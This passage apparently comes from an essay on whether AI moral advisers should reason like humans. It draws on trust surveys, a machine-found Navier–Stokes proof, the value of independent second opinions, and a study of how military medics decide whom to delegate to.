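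The wording probably influenced these answers, since few people would turn down a thoughtful, informed adviser. That description fits an idealised reasoner better than an average one, so the survey is better evidence that people want good reasoning they can recognise than that they want human reasoning with its usual faults. Participants also rated, from 0 to 5, how much various qualities would increase their trust. High stakes raised the importance of deciding as the user would by 0.37 points, of a clear explanation by 0.80, and of correcting the user's biases by 0.76. When a decision matters most, people seem to care more about understanding the system and avoiding their own mistakes than about having it think like them.

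Critics would judge AI by its results. Keswani and colleagues quote one group who say that trust should rest primarily on "objective performance". This works well when someone can check the answer. In 2026 an OpenAI model proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Mathematicians can check the proof whether or not the model found it as a person would. But nobody can check an answer to Ruth's question in this way, so a critic who wants to judge moral advice by its results must first say which results are good.

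Reasoning differently can also be an advantage, because two reasoners who think alike tend to miss the same things. Suppose Ruth and an AI system each overlook 20% of the dangers in her father's driving. Both will miss only 4% of the dangers if their oversights are independent, but the full 20% if they reason identically. In practice, people often fail to benefit from a second opinion, as did the raters who caught fewer of Sonnet's errors after seeing its suggestions. They might benefit more if they could follow the unfamiliar reasoning well enough to see where it differs from their own.

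Much of the dispute depends on how closely an AI's reasoning has to match a person's. Keswani and colleagues describe research on military medics, who accepted colleagues who weighed good reasons differently, but often not colleagues who used a reason the medics thought should have no weight. The medics would let a colleague who accepted more or less personal risk than they did, within professional limits, decide which patients to treat first. But medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions often refused to delegate to someone who put their own group first.
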